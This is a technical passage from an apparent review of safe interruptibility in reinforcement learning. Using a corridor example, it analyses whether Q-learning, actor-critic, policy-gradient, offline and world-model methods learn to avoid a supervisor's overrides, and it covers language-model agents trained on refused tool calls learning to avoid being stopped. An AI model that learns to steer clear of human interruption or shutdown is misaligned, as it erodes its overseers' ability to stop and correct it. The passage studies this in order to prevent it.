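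where $\eta_n$ is the error left by imperfect fitting. Interruptions affect only $\eta_n$. The number of samples that suffices for a given accuracy grows with $1/\xi^2$, where $\xi$ is a lower bound on how often any pair occurs. If Forward in cell 2 sets that bound, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies the sample requirement by 2,500. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual slowdown may be much smaller.

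### When a target network stabilises learning

In *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) analyse learners that take a fixed number of fitting steps between refreshes of the target network. With a constant learning rate, a target network can make learning converge where ordinary updates diverge, but it doesn't affect whether learning converges if the rate decays to zero.

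For linear Q-learning, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* proves that if repeated full refitting is stable and the learning rate is suitable, every sufficiently long refresh interval leads to an exact solution of the projected Bellman equation. That equation contains the visitation distribution, so target updates do not reduce the supervisor's influence. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) also treats ordinary updates, full refitting and partial refitting as ways of solving one linear problem. Some other proofs change the algorithm and therefore the solution it reaches. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a 2021 proof by Zhang and colleagues in which learning converges to a regularised solution.

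Interruptions can break the stability condition. In the corridor where the features fix Forward's value in cell 1 at half its value in cell 2, each refit multiplies $w$ by $0.45/(1.25-p)$ and adds a positive amount. Once $p$ reaches 0.8, that factor is at least 1 and $w$ grows without limit, as it did without a target network. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states more generally that, in linear value estimation, refitting to frozen targets converges on on-policy data but can be unstable on off-policy data, and a target network doesn't necessarily prevent this.

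Fellows and colleagues show that, when estimating the value of a fixed policy, an added penalty can always secure stability without changing the solutions. Q-learning instead takes a maximum over actions, which in this corridor leaves no solution for the penalty to preserve when $p \ge 0.8$. There is even less theory for neural networks. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) sets out to cover sampled data, nonlinear approximation and any refresh interval together, and notes that guarantees for all three at once remain scarce.

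### Where each algorithm gets its next action

Taking the maximum over actions, as a deep Q-network does, is practical when there are a few possible actions but not when an action is a set of motor torques. DDPG, TD3 and SAC therefore train a policy network, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates Q-values. None of them needs the action that was executed next to compute the critic's target. DDPG takes the next action from a delayed copy of the actor, TD3 does the same with a little noise added, and SAC samples from the current actor.

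The actor's own update doesn't need it either. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give the rule for a deterministic actor $\pi_\phi$ as

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\Big]$$

with states $s$ drawn from the replay buffer $D$. The actor shifts its action in whichever direction the critic rates more highly, starting from the action it would choose now. If the buffer stores executed actions and nobody filters the next action, these three algorithms are deep relatives of Virtual Sarsa. They lack its convergence theorem, though, and they depend on the critic being right near the intended action, where a supervisor who nearly always overrides the agent leaves little data.

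REINFORCE works without a critic. After an episode, it changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return $G_t$ that followed:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$$

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that REINFORCE makes the executed action more likely in that state if the return is positive and less likely if it is negative. The update does not involve choosing a next action. In the corridor, the return after Enter includes the effect of any override, so REINFORCE switches to the detour at the same interruption rate as Sarsa, about 0.136.

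A2C and PPO replace part of the return with an estimated state value $V(s)$. Shortening the observed part of the return protects Q-learning from later overrides, but not A2C or PPO, because a state value averages over everything that happened in the state. A table of Q-values can store separate values for Forward and Stop, but $V$ has only one value per state, which in cell 2 is $1-p$ even if the learner estimates it perfectly.

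| Algorithm | What follows the recorded step in the update | Do later overrides enter directly? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Best action according to the delayed copy | No |
| DDPG, TD3 | Action from the delayed actor | No |
| SAC | Action from the current actor, plus a bonus for randomness | No |
| REINFORCE | All observed later rewards | Yes |
| A2C, PPO | Observed rewards, then a state value | Yes |

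SAC's bonus means that it estimates the values of a slightly different task, but the bonus doesn't depend on the supervisor.

### Probability ratios need the right log

Some policy-gradient methods reweight data with a probability ratio, which might look like a way to remove interruptions. If a process $\mu$ generated the actions and the designer wants averages for the policy $\pi$, each action gets the weight

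$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

This is importance sampling. To remove interruptions, $\mu$ has to be the probability that the action was executed, with the supervisor included.

Suppose the agent's policy in cell 2 chooses Forward 95% of the time and Stop 5% of the time. At $p = 0.5$, Forward happens on 47.5% of visits and Stop on 52.5%. If the log records those probabilities, Forward has weight $0.95/0.475 = 2$, Stop has weight $0.05/0.525 \approx 0.095$, and the weighted average reward is 0.95, which is what the agent would earn without a supervisor. But the software usually logs the policy's own probabilities, which attributes the supervisor's choices to the agent. Each weight is then $0.95/0.95$ or $0.05/0.05$, which is 1, so the average stays at 0.475.

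V-trace, a correction for agents that learn from slightly outdated policies, also caps the ratio so that a few large weights don't dominate. The cap matters more as interruptions become more frequent. The table shows the value of cell 2 with a cap of 1.

| Probability of interruption $p$ | Policy's own probabilities logged | Executed probabilities, capped | Executed probabilities, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
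| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.655 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.95 |

Even with a correct log, a V-trace learner that explores only in cell 2 would come to prefer the detour at $p$ of about two-thirds. Without V-trace's cap on importance weights, the estimate is right on average, but at $p = 0.99$ it depends on rare visits that each carry a weight of 100.

PPO uses its ratio for a different purpose, which is to discourage large policy changes. The ratio compares the current policy with the policy that gathered the data, and PPO clips it. On the first pass over new data the two policies are the same, so the ratio is 1 whatever the supervisor did. Logging the executed probabilities would not be enough either, because PPO weights each step by that step's own ratio. Nobody interferes at the start of the corridor, so Enter's ratio is correctly 1. The override comes two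 steps later and affects Enter's update through the return. To remove that effect, the learner would have to weight the later rewards as well.

Importance-sampling ratios cannot correct for a supervisor who always intervenes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) discusses combining policy gradients with a shield that rejects unsafe actions until the policy proposes an acceptable one. This makes learning off-policy, and guaranteeing an optimal policy requires that every action the policy might choose has some chance of being executed. The paper's own method builds the shield's safety judgements into the policy gradient and keeps a convergence guarantee, but the underlying policy is unlikely to match the one that would have been learned without a shield.

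### A bandit that inverts the policy

Langlois and Everitt's appendix contains an experiment in which the modification depends on the action probabilities themselves. The task has one state and three actions, which pay 1, 0 and −1, and each episode lasts one step. The executed action follows

$$P_A(a \mid \pi) = \frac{e^{-3\pi(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-3\pi(a')}}$$

so the actions that the policy favours are the least likely to happen. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and averaged the final policies.

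| Algorithm | Pays 1 | Pays 0 | Pays −1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Evolution strategies | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |

Empirical Sarsa matches the two indifferent algorithms here because a one-step episode has no next action for the supervisor to change. Evolution strategies do best by mostly choosing the worst action, which the inversion turns into the best one. REINFORCE does worse than the algorithms that ignore the modification, even though it learns from the rewards it actually received, and Langlois and Everitt left this unexplained.

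The simplest version of REINFORCE doesn't reproduce this result. Suppose the policy is a softmax with one adjustable score per action, and the update uses the executed action and its reward. At probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0, the average update raises the first action's score relative to the second's by

$$P_A(1) - \big(\pi(1)-\pi(2)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[R] \approx 0.15 + 0.02 \times 0.54 \approx 0.16$$

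times the learning rate. The policy should therefore keep moving towards the first action and end up where Q-learning does.

The prediction changes if the method subtracts the average reward as a baseline, which policy-gradient methods often do to reduce noise. In an ordinary task, the actions come from $\pi$ and the terms multiplying the baseline cancel, so the average update is unchanged. Those terms don't cancel when the actions come from $P_A$. With this baseline, the same calculation gives a stable policy that picks the first action about two-thirds of the time and the second about one-third. This is similar to the reported mixture but doesn't match it, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation.

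Adding the uninterruptible action Creep to cell 2 creates the same problem in the corridor. At $p = 0.5$, REINFORCE on executed actions learns to creep if it uses no baseline. If it subtracts the average reward, the result depends on the initial policy. A policy that intends Forward on more than about 58% of visits, and otherwise creeps, moves towards Forward. Below that share, it moves towards Creep. The choice of baseline, which designers normally treat as noise reduction, can therefore decide whether the agent adapts to the supervisor.

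### A next action that keeps changing

The convergence proof for Virtual Sarsa requires the policy that supplies next actions to converge. Deep networks may never meet this condition. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the highest-rated action changes during training on Atari games. After one update on a small batch, it changed in roughly 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, the rate was still about 5% per update.

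Fixing the training data did not remove this churn, nor did replacing bootstrapped targets with observed returns. Switching from a deep network to a linear function of fixed features reduced it sharply. The cause therefore seems to be the way deep networks generalise. Tang and Berseth give the mechanism to first order. When an update corrects an error $\delta$ at one pair $(s,a)$, the value of another pair $(\bar s,\bar a)$ changes by about

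$$\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^\top\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)$$

times the learning rate. The corridor with one shared number is an extreme case of this. At $p = 0.9$ and $w = 0.5$, every update in cell 1 lowers Forward's value in cell 2 by 0.05 times the learning rate, and an update in cell 2 raises it by 0.5 times the learning rate. The supervisor allows one of the second kind for every ten of the first, so the two effects cancel and $w$ stays at 0.5.

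How much churn affects the target depends on the algorithm. In a plain deep Q-network, the frozen copy chooses the next action, so that choice changes only when the copy is refreshed. The double Q-learning agent that Schaul and colleagues studied chooses the next action with the current network and values it with the frozen copy. It refreshed the copy every 120,000 frames and made one update every 16 frames, so its choice of next action could change thousands of times between refreshes. Freezing the copy for longer has a drawback, because the copy goes out of date. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in 97.8% of snapshots across four small Atari-like games, the current network was closer to the next frozen copy than the existing copy was.

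Swapping two actions with almost equal values barely changes a target. But if churn switched the actor's choice in cell 2 from Forward to Stop, Forward in cell 1 would get a target of 0, the same target that an override produces under Sarsa. The supervisor doesn't cause this churn, but it reduces the data that would correct it, so the effects of churn and supervision could compound. Schaul and colleagues, and Tang and Berseth, studied agents without supervisors, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

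Tang and Berseth found that churn in the critic and churn in the actor amplify each other, and reduced both by penalising changes in the networks' outputs on a separate batch of data. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) holds the policy fixed until its value estimates settle. In that paper's gridworld experiment, ordinary PPO avoided some regions because of early, inaccurate values, so it never gathered the data that would have corrected them. Holding the policy fixed brings a virtual next action closer to what the tabular proof assumes, but PPO's returns would still include any overrides.

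### Language models trained on outcomes

Language-model agents that search the web or call other software mostly learn by policy gradient. According to *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), developers of research agents widely use PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO has the model attempt a task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the group. *SENTINEL* (2026) writes the usual objective for tool-using agents as

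$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_{\text{task}}(\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is the whole interaction and the reward depends on whether the final result satisfies the request.

Suppose the model writes a tool call and a permission system refuses it. The intended action was the call, and the executed action was a refusal. If the refusal makes the task fail, the attempt's reward falls, and the interruption affects what the model learns. The objective has no equivalent of the maximum over next actions that makes tabular Q-learning indifferent to interruptions, so the tabular guarantee never covered these agents.

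GRPO can be applied to the corridor by scoring each attempt on its undiscounted final reward. Suppose that five of ten attempts take the detour and earn 0.7 each. The other five enter at $p = 0.4$; three earn 1, and the supervisor stops the other two, which earn 0. The group average is 0.65, so each detour is 0.05 above it, while the attempts that entered are on average 0.05 below it. The update therefore makes entering less likely, even though every uninterrupted attempt to enter earned more than the detour.

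The usual loss masks don't remove a refused call from the update. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) describes the standard mask, which computes the loss only on text the model wrote and excludes text returned by a tool. A refusal message would also be excluded, but the refused call and everything the model wrote before it stay in, and all of that text carries the attempt's lower score.

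Developers of these systems already correct one mismatch between intended and actual probabilities. They often generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token (a word or piece of a word) even with identical parameters. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the difference was small on average but could reach 1.0 for extreme tokens. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction requires the probabilities the generating program used to sample the text, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses them to select which unsuccessful attempts to leave out of training.

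This is the right principle for interruptions too, but the ratios cover the choice of words, not whether a tool call went through. If both programs assign a call the same probability, its ratio is 1 even if the permission system then refuses it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a token's ratio corrects only the choice of that token and doesn't reweight the text before it. Ratios for whole attempts would reweight it, but they vary so much over long texts that developers cap them or discard extreme cases. In experiments in *Beyond Precision* (2026), such corrections sometimes only delayed the collapse of training.

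No published experiment appears to train a language model by policy gradient while varying how often its tool calls are refused. The closest evidence comes from *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents under security policies of different strictness. Under a strict policy, 675 of 2,051 trials had at least one refusal, and on tasks that the policy affected, failed trials had 2.7 times as many refusals as successful ones. The paper calls this an association and not a cause, since an agent that is already failing may also try more forbidden actions. If refusals do cause some of the failures, training on those outcomes would teach the agent to avoid refusals.

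That may be what the developer wants for a permanent permission rule or a safety filter that stays on, but it's different when a person stops a run because something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers put shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. This protects the operator's ability to stop the agent, but an agent trained on the outcomes of stopped runs can still learn to avoid situations in which people stop it.

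## What happens when the agent rarely gets past an interruption?

The tabular theorems require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong show that an agent can meet this condition even if its supervisor always wants to interrupt it in some state. But over a finite training run, an agent using their method can end up trying some actions very few times.

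### How many tries the schedule allows

Orseau and Armstrong's first schedule depends on $n$, the number of visits to the state so far. The agent explores with probability $\varepsilon = c/\sqrt{n}$ and obeys an interruption with probability $\theta = 1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are $m$ actions, and consider one that the agent doesn't currently rate best. It happens if the interruption fails and the agent then picks that action while exploring. On the $n$-th visit, the probability of this is at least

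$$(1-\theta)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{m} = \frac{c\,c'}{m\,n}$$

The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, so these probabilities also add up to infinity. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that the action happens infinitely often. If the probabilities fell like $1/n^{1.1}$ instead, their sum would be finite and the agent could stop trying the action for good.

To see what this means in finite time, take four actions and $c = c' = 1$, and let the supervisor try to interrupt on every visit with some other action. Over $N$ visits, the expected number of tries of an action that is never the greedy one (the one the agent rates best) is

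$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{4n} \approx \tfrac14\,(\ln N + 0.577)$$

The greedy action happens when the interruption fails and the agent either doesn't explore or picks that action by chance. Its expected count is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(1-\frac{3}{4\sqrt n}\Big) \approx 2\sqrt N - 1.46 - \tfrac34\,(\ln N + 0.577)$$

| Visits to the state | Tries of a non-greedy action | Tries of the greedy action |
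|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 191 |
| 1 million | 3.6 | 1,988 |
| 100 million | 4.7 | 19,984 |

After a million visits, the agent has tried the non-greedy action 3.6 times on average, and there is about a 2.6% chance that it has never tried it. Raising that average by one takes another 54 million visits. If the non-greedy action is the only way into a second state with the same kind of supervisor, the agent has tried each non-greedy action there about 0.5 times on average.

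Whether 3.6 tries are enough depends on the task and the learning rate. One try is enough if the action ends the episode with a fixed reward and the first update completely replaces the initial value. With noisy rewards, an average over so few tries is typically off by about half the standard deviation of a single reward. At the constant learning rate of 0.1 used earlier for the corridor, an entry needed 44 updates, and the expected number of tries reaches 44 only after about $10^{76}$ visits. This matters less in the corridor, because Forward soon becomes the greedy action in cell 2, but the schedule is weakest in tasks where the best action gets a poor early estimate.

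Orseau and Armstrong ask whether the interruption probability could rise to 1 faster without losing convergence. Their proof allows this to some extent, because it only requires $\varepsilon(1-\theta)$ to shrink no faster than $1/n$. For example, with $\varepsilon = n^{-0.1}$ and $1-\theta = n^{-0.9}$, the agent ignores about 30 commands in a million visits instead of about 2,000, and a non-greedy action still gets 3.6 tries on average. However, the agent still explores in 25% of its choices after a million visits.

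In their second schedule, $\varepsilon$ and $1-\theta$ both shrink like $1/\log t$, as in the pruning schedule of El Mhamdi and colleagues. If the agent is in the supervised state at every step, it tries a given non-greedy action about 1,560 times in a million steps but ignores about 78,600 commands. Orseau and Armstrong faced the same trade-off with their idealised planning agent. Its original exploration rate of $1/t$ would have required $\theta = 1 - 1/\log\log t$, which they call unsatisfyingly slow, so they made the agent explore more often. With that $\theta$, the agent would still ignore 38% of commands after a million steps.

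### When exploration never takes effect

Orseau and Armstrong can choose $\theta$ because it is part of the agent. In Langlois and Everitt's more general model, the modification rule $P_A$ can block every exploratory action, so they remark that choosing a random action with probability ε doesn't guarantee that the agent explores. In their first example, the modification restricts the agent to a permitted set of actions and rescales the policy's probabilities within that set, so the agent never takes a forbidden action, however much it explores.

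One of their test environments, a version of an off-switch gridworld, has a similar gap. An interruption moves the agent into an extra cell where the supervisor overrides it at every step. Most actions never happen in that cell, so the environment doesn't meet the conditions of their convergence theorem. The table entries for those actions keep their initial values. If one of those values started high enough, the route into the cell would look attractive to the agent, and no later experience would correct the value.

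Exploration in one state can also affect what happens in another. In Langlois and Everitt's oversight experiment, the supervisor simulates the agent's policy and aborts its real action if the simulated agent exploits a flaw in the reward. They kept the exploration rate at 10%, with three actions available, so an agent that prefers to exploit the flaw does something else in 6.7% of simulations, and the supervisor then lets its real action through. If exploration faded to zero, as their theorem for Virtual Sarsa requires, the supervisor would let that agent's real action through less and less often.

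Human supervisors may be more or less likely to interrupt depending on what the agent has just been doing. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes a study of real interventions and proposes a model in which people decide whether to step in based on the agent's recent progress. Random exploration often makes little progress, so such a supervisor may interrupt it more often than competent behaviour.

### When the action never happens

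At $p = 1$, a table keeps the initial value the designer gave Forward in cell 2. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove a general version of this result for learning from a fixed set of transitions. Tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values of a different task, in which each state-action pair missing from that set ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value.

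In the corridor, an initial value $q_0 \ge 0$ for Forward in cell 2 makes Enter worth $0.81\,q_0$. The agent takes the detour if $q_0$ is 0 and enters if $q_0$ is 1. If $q_0$ is 10, the largest possible return with rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, Enter is worth 8.1. The initial value the designer chooses therefore determines whether the agent avoids the supervisor.

In a neural network, updates for other state-action pairs move the estimate for Forward in cell 2 away from its initial value. With one shared number for Forward in both cells, the earlier formulas give 0 at $p = 1$ in the original corridor and 10 in the version that draws the agent in. Neither value is based on evidence about Forward in cell 2.

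### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues use the term extrapolation error for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that the data don't cover. They describe three causes, and all of them can arise from interruptions:

- The data may contain no examples of an action, as when the supervisor always overrides it.
- There may be too few examples to estimate the probabilities of random outcomes, as with 3.6 tries.
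- Training may give little weight to the actions that the current policy would choose, because the supervisor usually replaces them.

Extrapolation errors can go in either direction, but the maximum in Q-learning's target favours overestimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the maximum can select an action the data never contain, and that bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier states. Suppose cell 2 has ten actions that the supervisor always overrides, each with a true value of 0. If the network's estimates for them vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54. Enter then appears to be worth about 1.25, so the agent usually heads for a cell where it will only be interrupted.

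An agent that acts freely can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action, getting a low reward and lowering the estimate. An agent that is always interrupted in that state may intend to take the action on every visit without ever observing its result. For that action, it is in effect learning from a fixed dataset, even though it still collects experience elsewhere.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the fixed-data case on a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents with DDPG, the actor-critic algorithm described earlier, on three sources of data:

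- a million steps from another DDPG agent's whole training run, with a lot of random exploration;
- the buffer of another DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, so that both trained on the same data;
- a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task.

In all three cases, the new agent did much worse than the one that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The third case most closely resembles having a competent supervisor make every decision. In that case, the new agent soon preferred actions that the expert hadn't taken, because its critic overestimated their value.

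*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) later found similar problems in Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. Existing algorithms trained on fixed data from several games did worse than both the policy that collected the data and a deep Q-network that could gather its own data.

The difficulty of estimating a missing action's value also depends on where the action lies. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) distinguishes missing actions that lie between recorded ones from those outside the range of the data, where extrapolation is much harder because the data place no limit on the values. The average recorded action in its datasets was about 60–80% of the maximum possible size, but the policy with the highest estimated value almost always chose actions at that maximum. This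 happened even with layer normalisation, which people use to keep value estimates under control by rescaling a network's internal signals.

If a supervisor always prevents sharp turns, the data contain only gentle turns, and the network has to extrapolate to sharper ones. That is harder than estimating a few blocked moderate turns, because the network would then have data on both gentler and sharper turns.

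### Methods that stay close to the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservatism as the field's dominant design principle, with algorithms treating actions outside the data pessimistically or keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. This limits extrapolation error, but if the recorded behaviour includes a supervisor's overrides, it also pulls the policy towards them.

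Fujimoto and colleagues' tabular method, batch-constrained Q-learning, takes the maximum only over actions that appear in the data for the next state. In the corridor, one uninterrupted Forward in cell 2 is enough to give Enter its correct value of 0.81. At $p = 1$, the only recorded action in cell 2 is Stop, so the method gives Enter a value of 0 and the agent takes the detour.

The distinction between these two cases is less sharp in their deep version, which trains a second network to imitate the recorded actions, samples several candidates from it, and takes the best one. Suppose it samples ten candidates in cell 2 and doesn't adjust them further. The probability that all ten are Stop is $p^{10}$, so Enter is worth $0.81(1-p^{10})$ and the agent switches to the detour when $p$ reaches about 0.82. With one candidate, Enter is worth $0.81(1-p)$, the same as under Sarsa.

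Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the Q-values themselves. Their method, usually called CQL, adds a term to the training error that lowers the values of actions from a chosen distribution $\mu$ and raises those of actions in the data. For one state, the quantity to minimise is

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_a \mu(a)\,Q(a) - \sum_a \pi_\beta(a)\,Q(a)\Big) + \tfrac12\sum_a \pi_\beta(a)\,\big(Q(a)-y(a)\big)^2$$

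Here $\pi_\beta$ is the distribution of recorded actions, $y$ is the ordinary update target, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

When the data contain executed actions, $\pi_\beta$ includes the supervisor's choices, so the supervisor can change the Q-values even in a table with correct records and one-step targets.

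The corridor's values follow directly from this formula, though Kumar and colleagues didn't study interruptions. Let the agent's policy always choose Forward, let $\mu$ be that policy, and apply a penalty of weight 0.1 in cell 2 only. The data there contain Forward with frequency $1-p$, so Forward's value is

$$1 - 0.1\left(\frac{1}{1-p} - 1\right) = 1 - \frac{0.1\,p}{1-p}$$

and Enter is worth $0.81$ times that. The agent prefers the detour once $p$ passes about 0.58. Stop gets a small bonus, since the data contain it and the policy doesn't choose it. Its value is 0.1, and above $p = 0.9$ it looks better than Forward.

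In one version that Kumar and colleagues tested, $\mu$ instead gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$. This weakens the pull, and the agent switches at about 0.71. The table shows the value of Enter for each method.

| Probability of interruption $p$ | Interruptions counted | CQL, policy always chooses Forward | CQL, exponential weights | Best of ten sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
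| 0.2 | 0.648 | 0.790 | 0.816 | 0.810 |
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.729 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| 0.8 | 0.162 | 0.486 | 0.620 | 0.723 |
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.399 | 0.528 |

Rare interruptions affect all three methods less than they affect an algorithm that counts them, but at $p = 0.9$ all three favour the detour. At this value of $p$, CQL with a policy that always chooses Forward assigns Enter a value no higher than Sarsa does.

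Kumar and colleagues also prove that the fixed-policy form of CQL maximises the return minus a penalty for differing from the data. For a policy that always chooses Forward, the penalty in cell 2 is proportional to $p/(1-p)$. The penalty depends on the proportions of actions in the data, not their number, so collecting more data at the same interruption rate doesn't help unless the designer also lowers $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues note that a smaller $\alpha$ is enough when there is more data.

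Other methods use a penalty that shrinks as data accumulate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes subtracting from each estimate an amount proportional to its uncertainty, so the policy avoids poorly covered actions even when their true value might be high. Suppose the penalty for Forward in cell 2 is $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of times it took effect. At $p = 0.8$, Enter is worth 0.63 after 100 passes and 0.79 after 10,000. The agent first avoids the corridor and later enters it, as long as someone keeps collecting passes through cell 2. An agent that chooses its own actions might keep taking the detour and collect very few passes.

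Pessimism cannot recover the missing value at $p = 1$. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one classic form of pessimism is equivalent to giving every action outside the data the lowest possible reward forever. With rewards between −1 and 1, Forward in cell 2 is then worth −10, so the agent prefers Stop. This is consistent with the usual guarantees. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimistic algorithms can compete with any policy that the data cover well, but at $p = 1$ the data cover only the detour and not a successful trip through the corridor.

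These methods are popular because they solve a serious problem. When Kumar and colleagues trained on 1% of the recorded data for the Atari game Q\*bert, CQL scored 14,012, while the best earlier method they compared scored 384. Recent work has mostly asked whether pessimism hurts generalisation. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) suggests that it may, citing evidence that broader coverage of states and actions goes with better generalisation. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that the pattern of pessimism matters more than the amount. It proves that, in some tasks with symmetries, mild pessimism that breaks a symmetry can generalise arbitrarily worse than strong pessimism that respects it. It also points out that uneven data can break a symmetry in this way. A supervisor who interrupts the agent in only one of two equivalent corridors would produce such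 data. However, no published offline-learning experiment appears to vary the interruption rate and measure how the learned values change.

Some researchers deliberately use the pull towards a supervisor's actions. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), the Q-network learns positive values for a person's actions and negative values for the robot actions that the person overrode. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) describes this training as a version of CQL for online learning without a reward function. It also warns against the simpler method of giving the agent a reward of 1 for each human action, because the agent could maximise its reward by misbehaving so that people always take control.

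## Can a learned world model bring the interruptions back?

A world model is a learned predictor of next states and rewards. An agent can search the model for a good plan or learn from experience simulated in it. In the corridor task, a planner can use the model to predict that Enter leads to cell 1, Forward then leads to cell 2, and a second Forward yields a predicted reward $\hat r$. It therefore values Enter at $0.81\,\hat r$, so the supervisor can affect this value only through $\hat r$.

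If the training data hold executed actions, every recorded Forward in cell 2 earned a reward of 1. The model therefore predicts $\hat r = 1$, and Enter has a value of 0.81 at any $p$ below 1. If the data hold intended actions, a fraction $p$ of the recorded Forwards earned 0, so the model predicts an average of $1-p$ and Enter has a value of $0.81(1-p)$. The planner is the same program in both cases and contains no reference to interruptions. With intended actions, the model represents the override as a property of the corridor, like a slippery floor.

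Q-learning from a replay buffer involves the same choice between recording intended and executed actions, but with a learned model that choice can also affect later tasks. A designer who gives the agent a new task in the same building may keep the old model. If that model learned from intended actions, it will still predict the old supervisor's pattern of interruptions during the new task.

The best-known planning agent of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained without giving it the rules of any game, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero chooses each action by search, sends it to the game, stores the trajectory, and later trains its model on the stored actions. Nobody overrides MuZero, so the action it chooses is always the one executed. With a stop button the two could differ, and the designer would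 have to decide which to store. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, because a human operator could take over their robot hand at any time. They store the operator's command, which is the executed action, as indifference requires.

### Practising inside the model

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) note that Dreamer, another family of agents, computes its policies from synthetic data alone. The policy acts inside the model, where nobody overrides it, so the intended and executed actions are the same at every simulated step.

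A world model can bring interruptions back, but one that simulates no interruptions can make an algorithm indifferent even if it isn't when it learns from real experience. In such a model, the next action in Sarsa's update is always the one the agent chose. REINFORCE gets a simulated return of 0.81 after Enter, whereas real trips average $0.81(1-p)$. Multi-step returns of any length contain no overrides.

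All of this assumes that the model learned from executed actions. If it learned from intended ones, a simulated Forward in cell 2 fails with probability $p$, and the policy learns to take the detour without being trained under a supervisor. These results follow from the definitions, but the main experiments on action modification have not confirmed them, because none of the four algorithms that Langlois and Everitt tested uses a world model.

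### Values learned from real returns

MuZero combines a model with values learned from real experience. Its network turns past observations into a hidden state. Given a hidden state and an action, the network predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and it predicts a value and a policy for each hidden state. In Atari games, the target for the value is a multi-step return made up of $n$ observed rewards followed by the search's value estimate, $\nu$. In board games, the target is the final result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes MuZero's training this way.

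Suppose MuZero learns the corridor from executed actions and always chooses Forward once inside. It correctly predicts a reward of 1 for Forward in cell 2. The overrides also don't directly affect its policy prediction, which is trained on how often the search tried each action, not on what happened afterwards. But its value for cell 2 is $1-p$, because the observed rewards include the effects of the overrides. If $n$ is at least 2, its value for cell 1 is $0.9(1-p)$.

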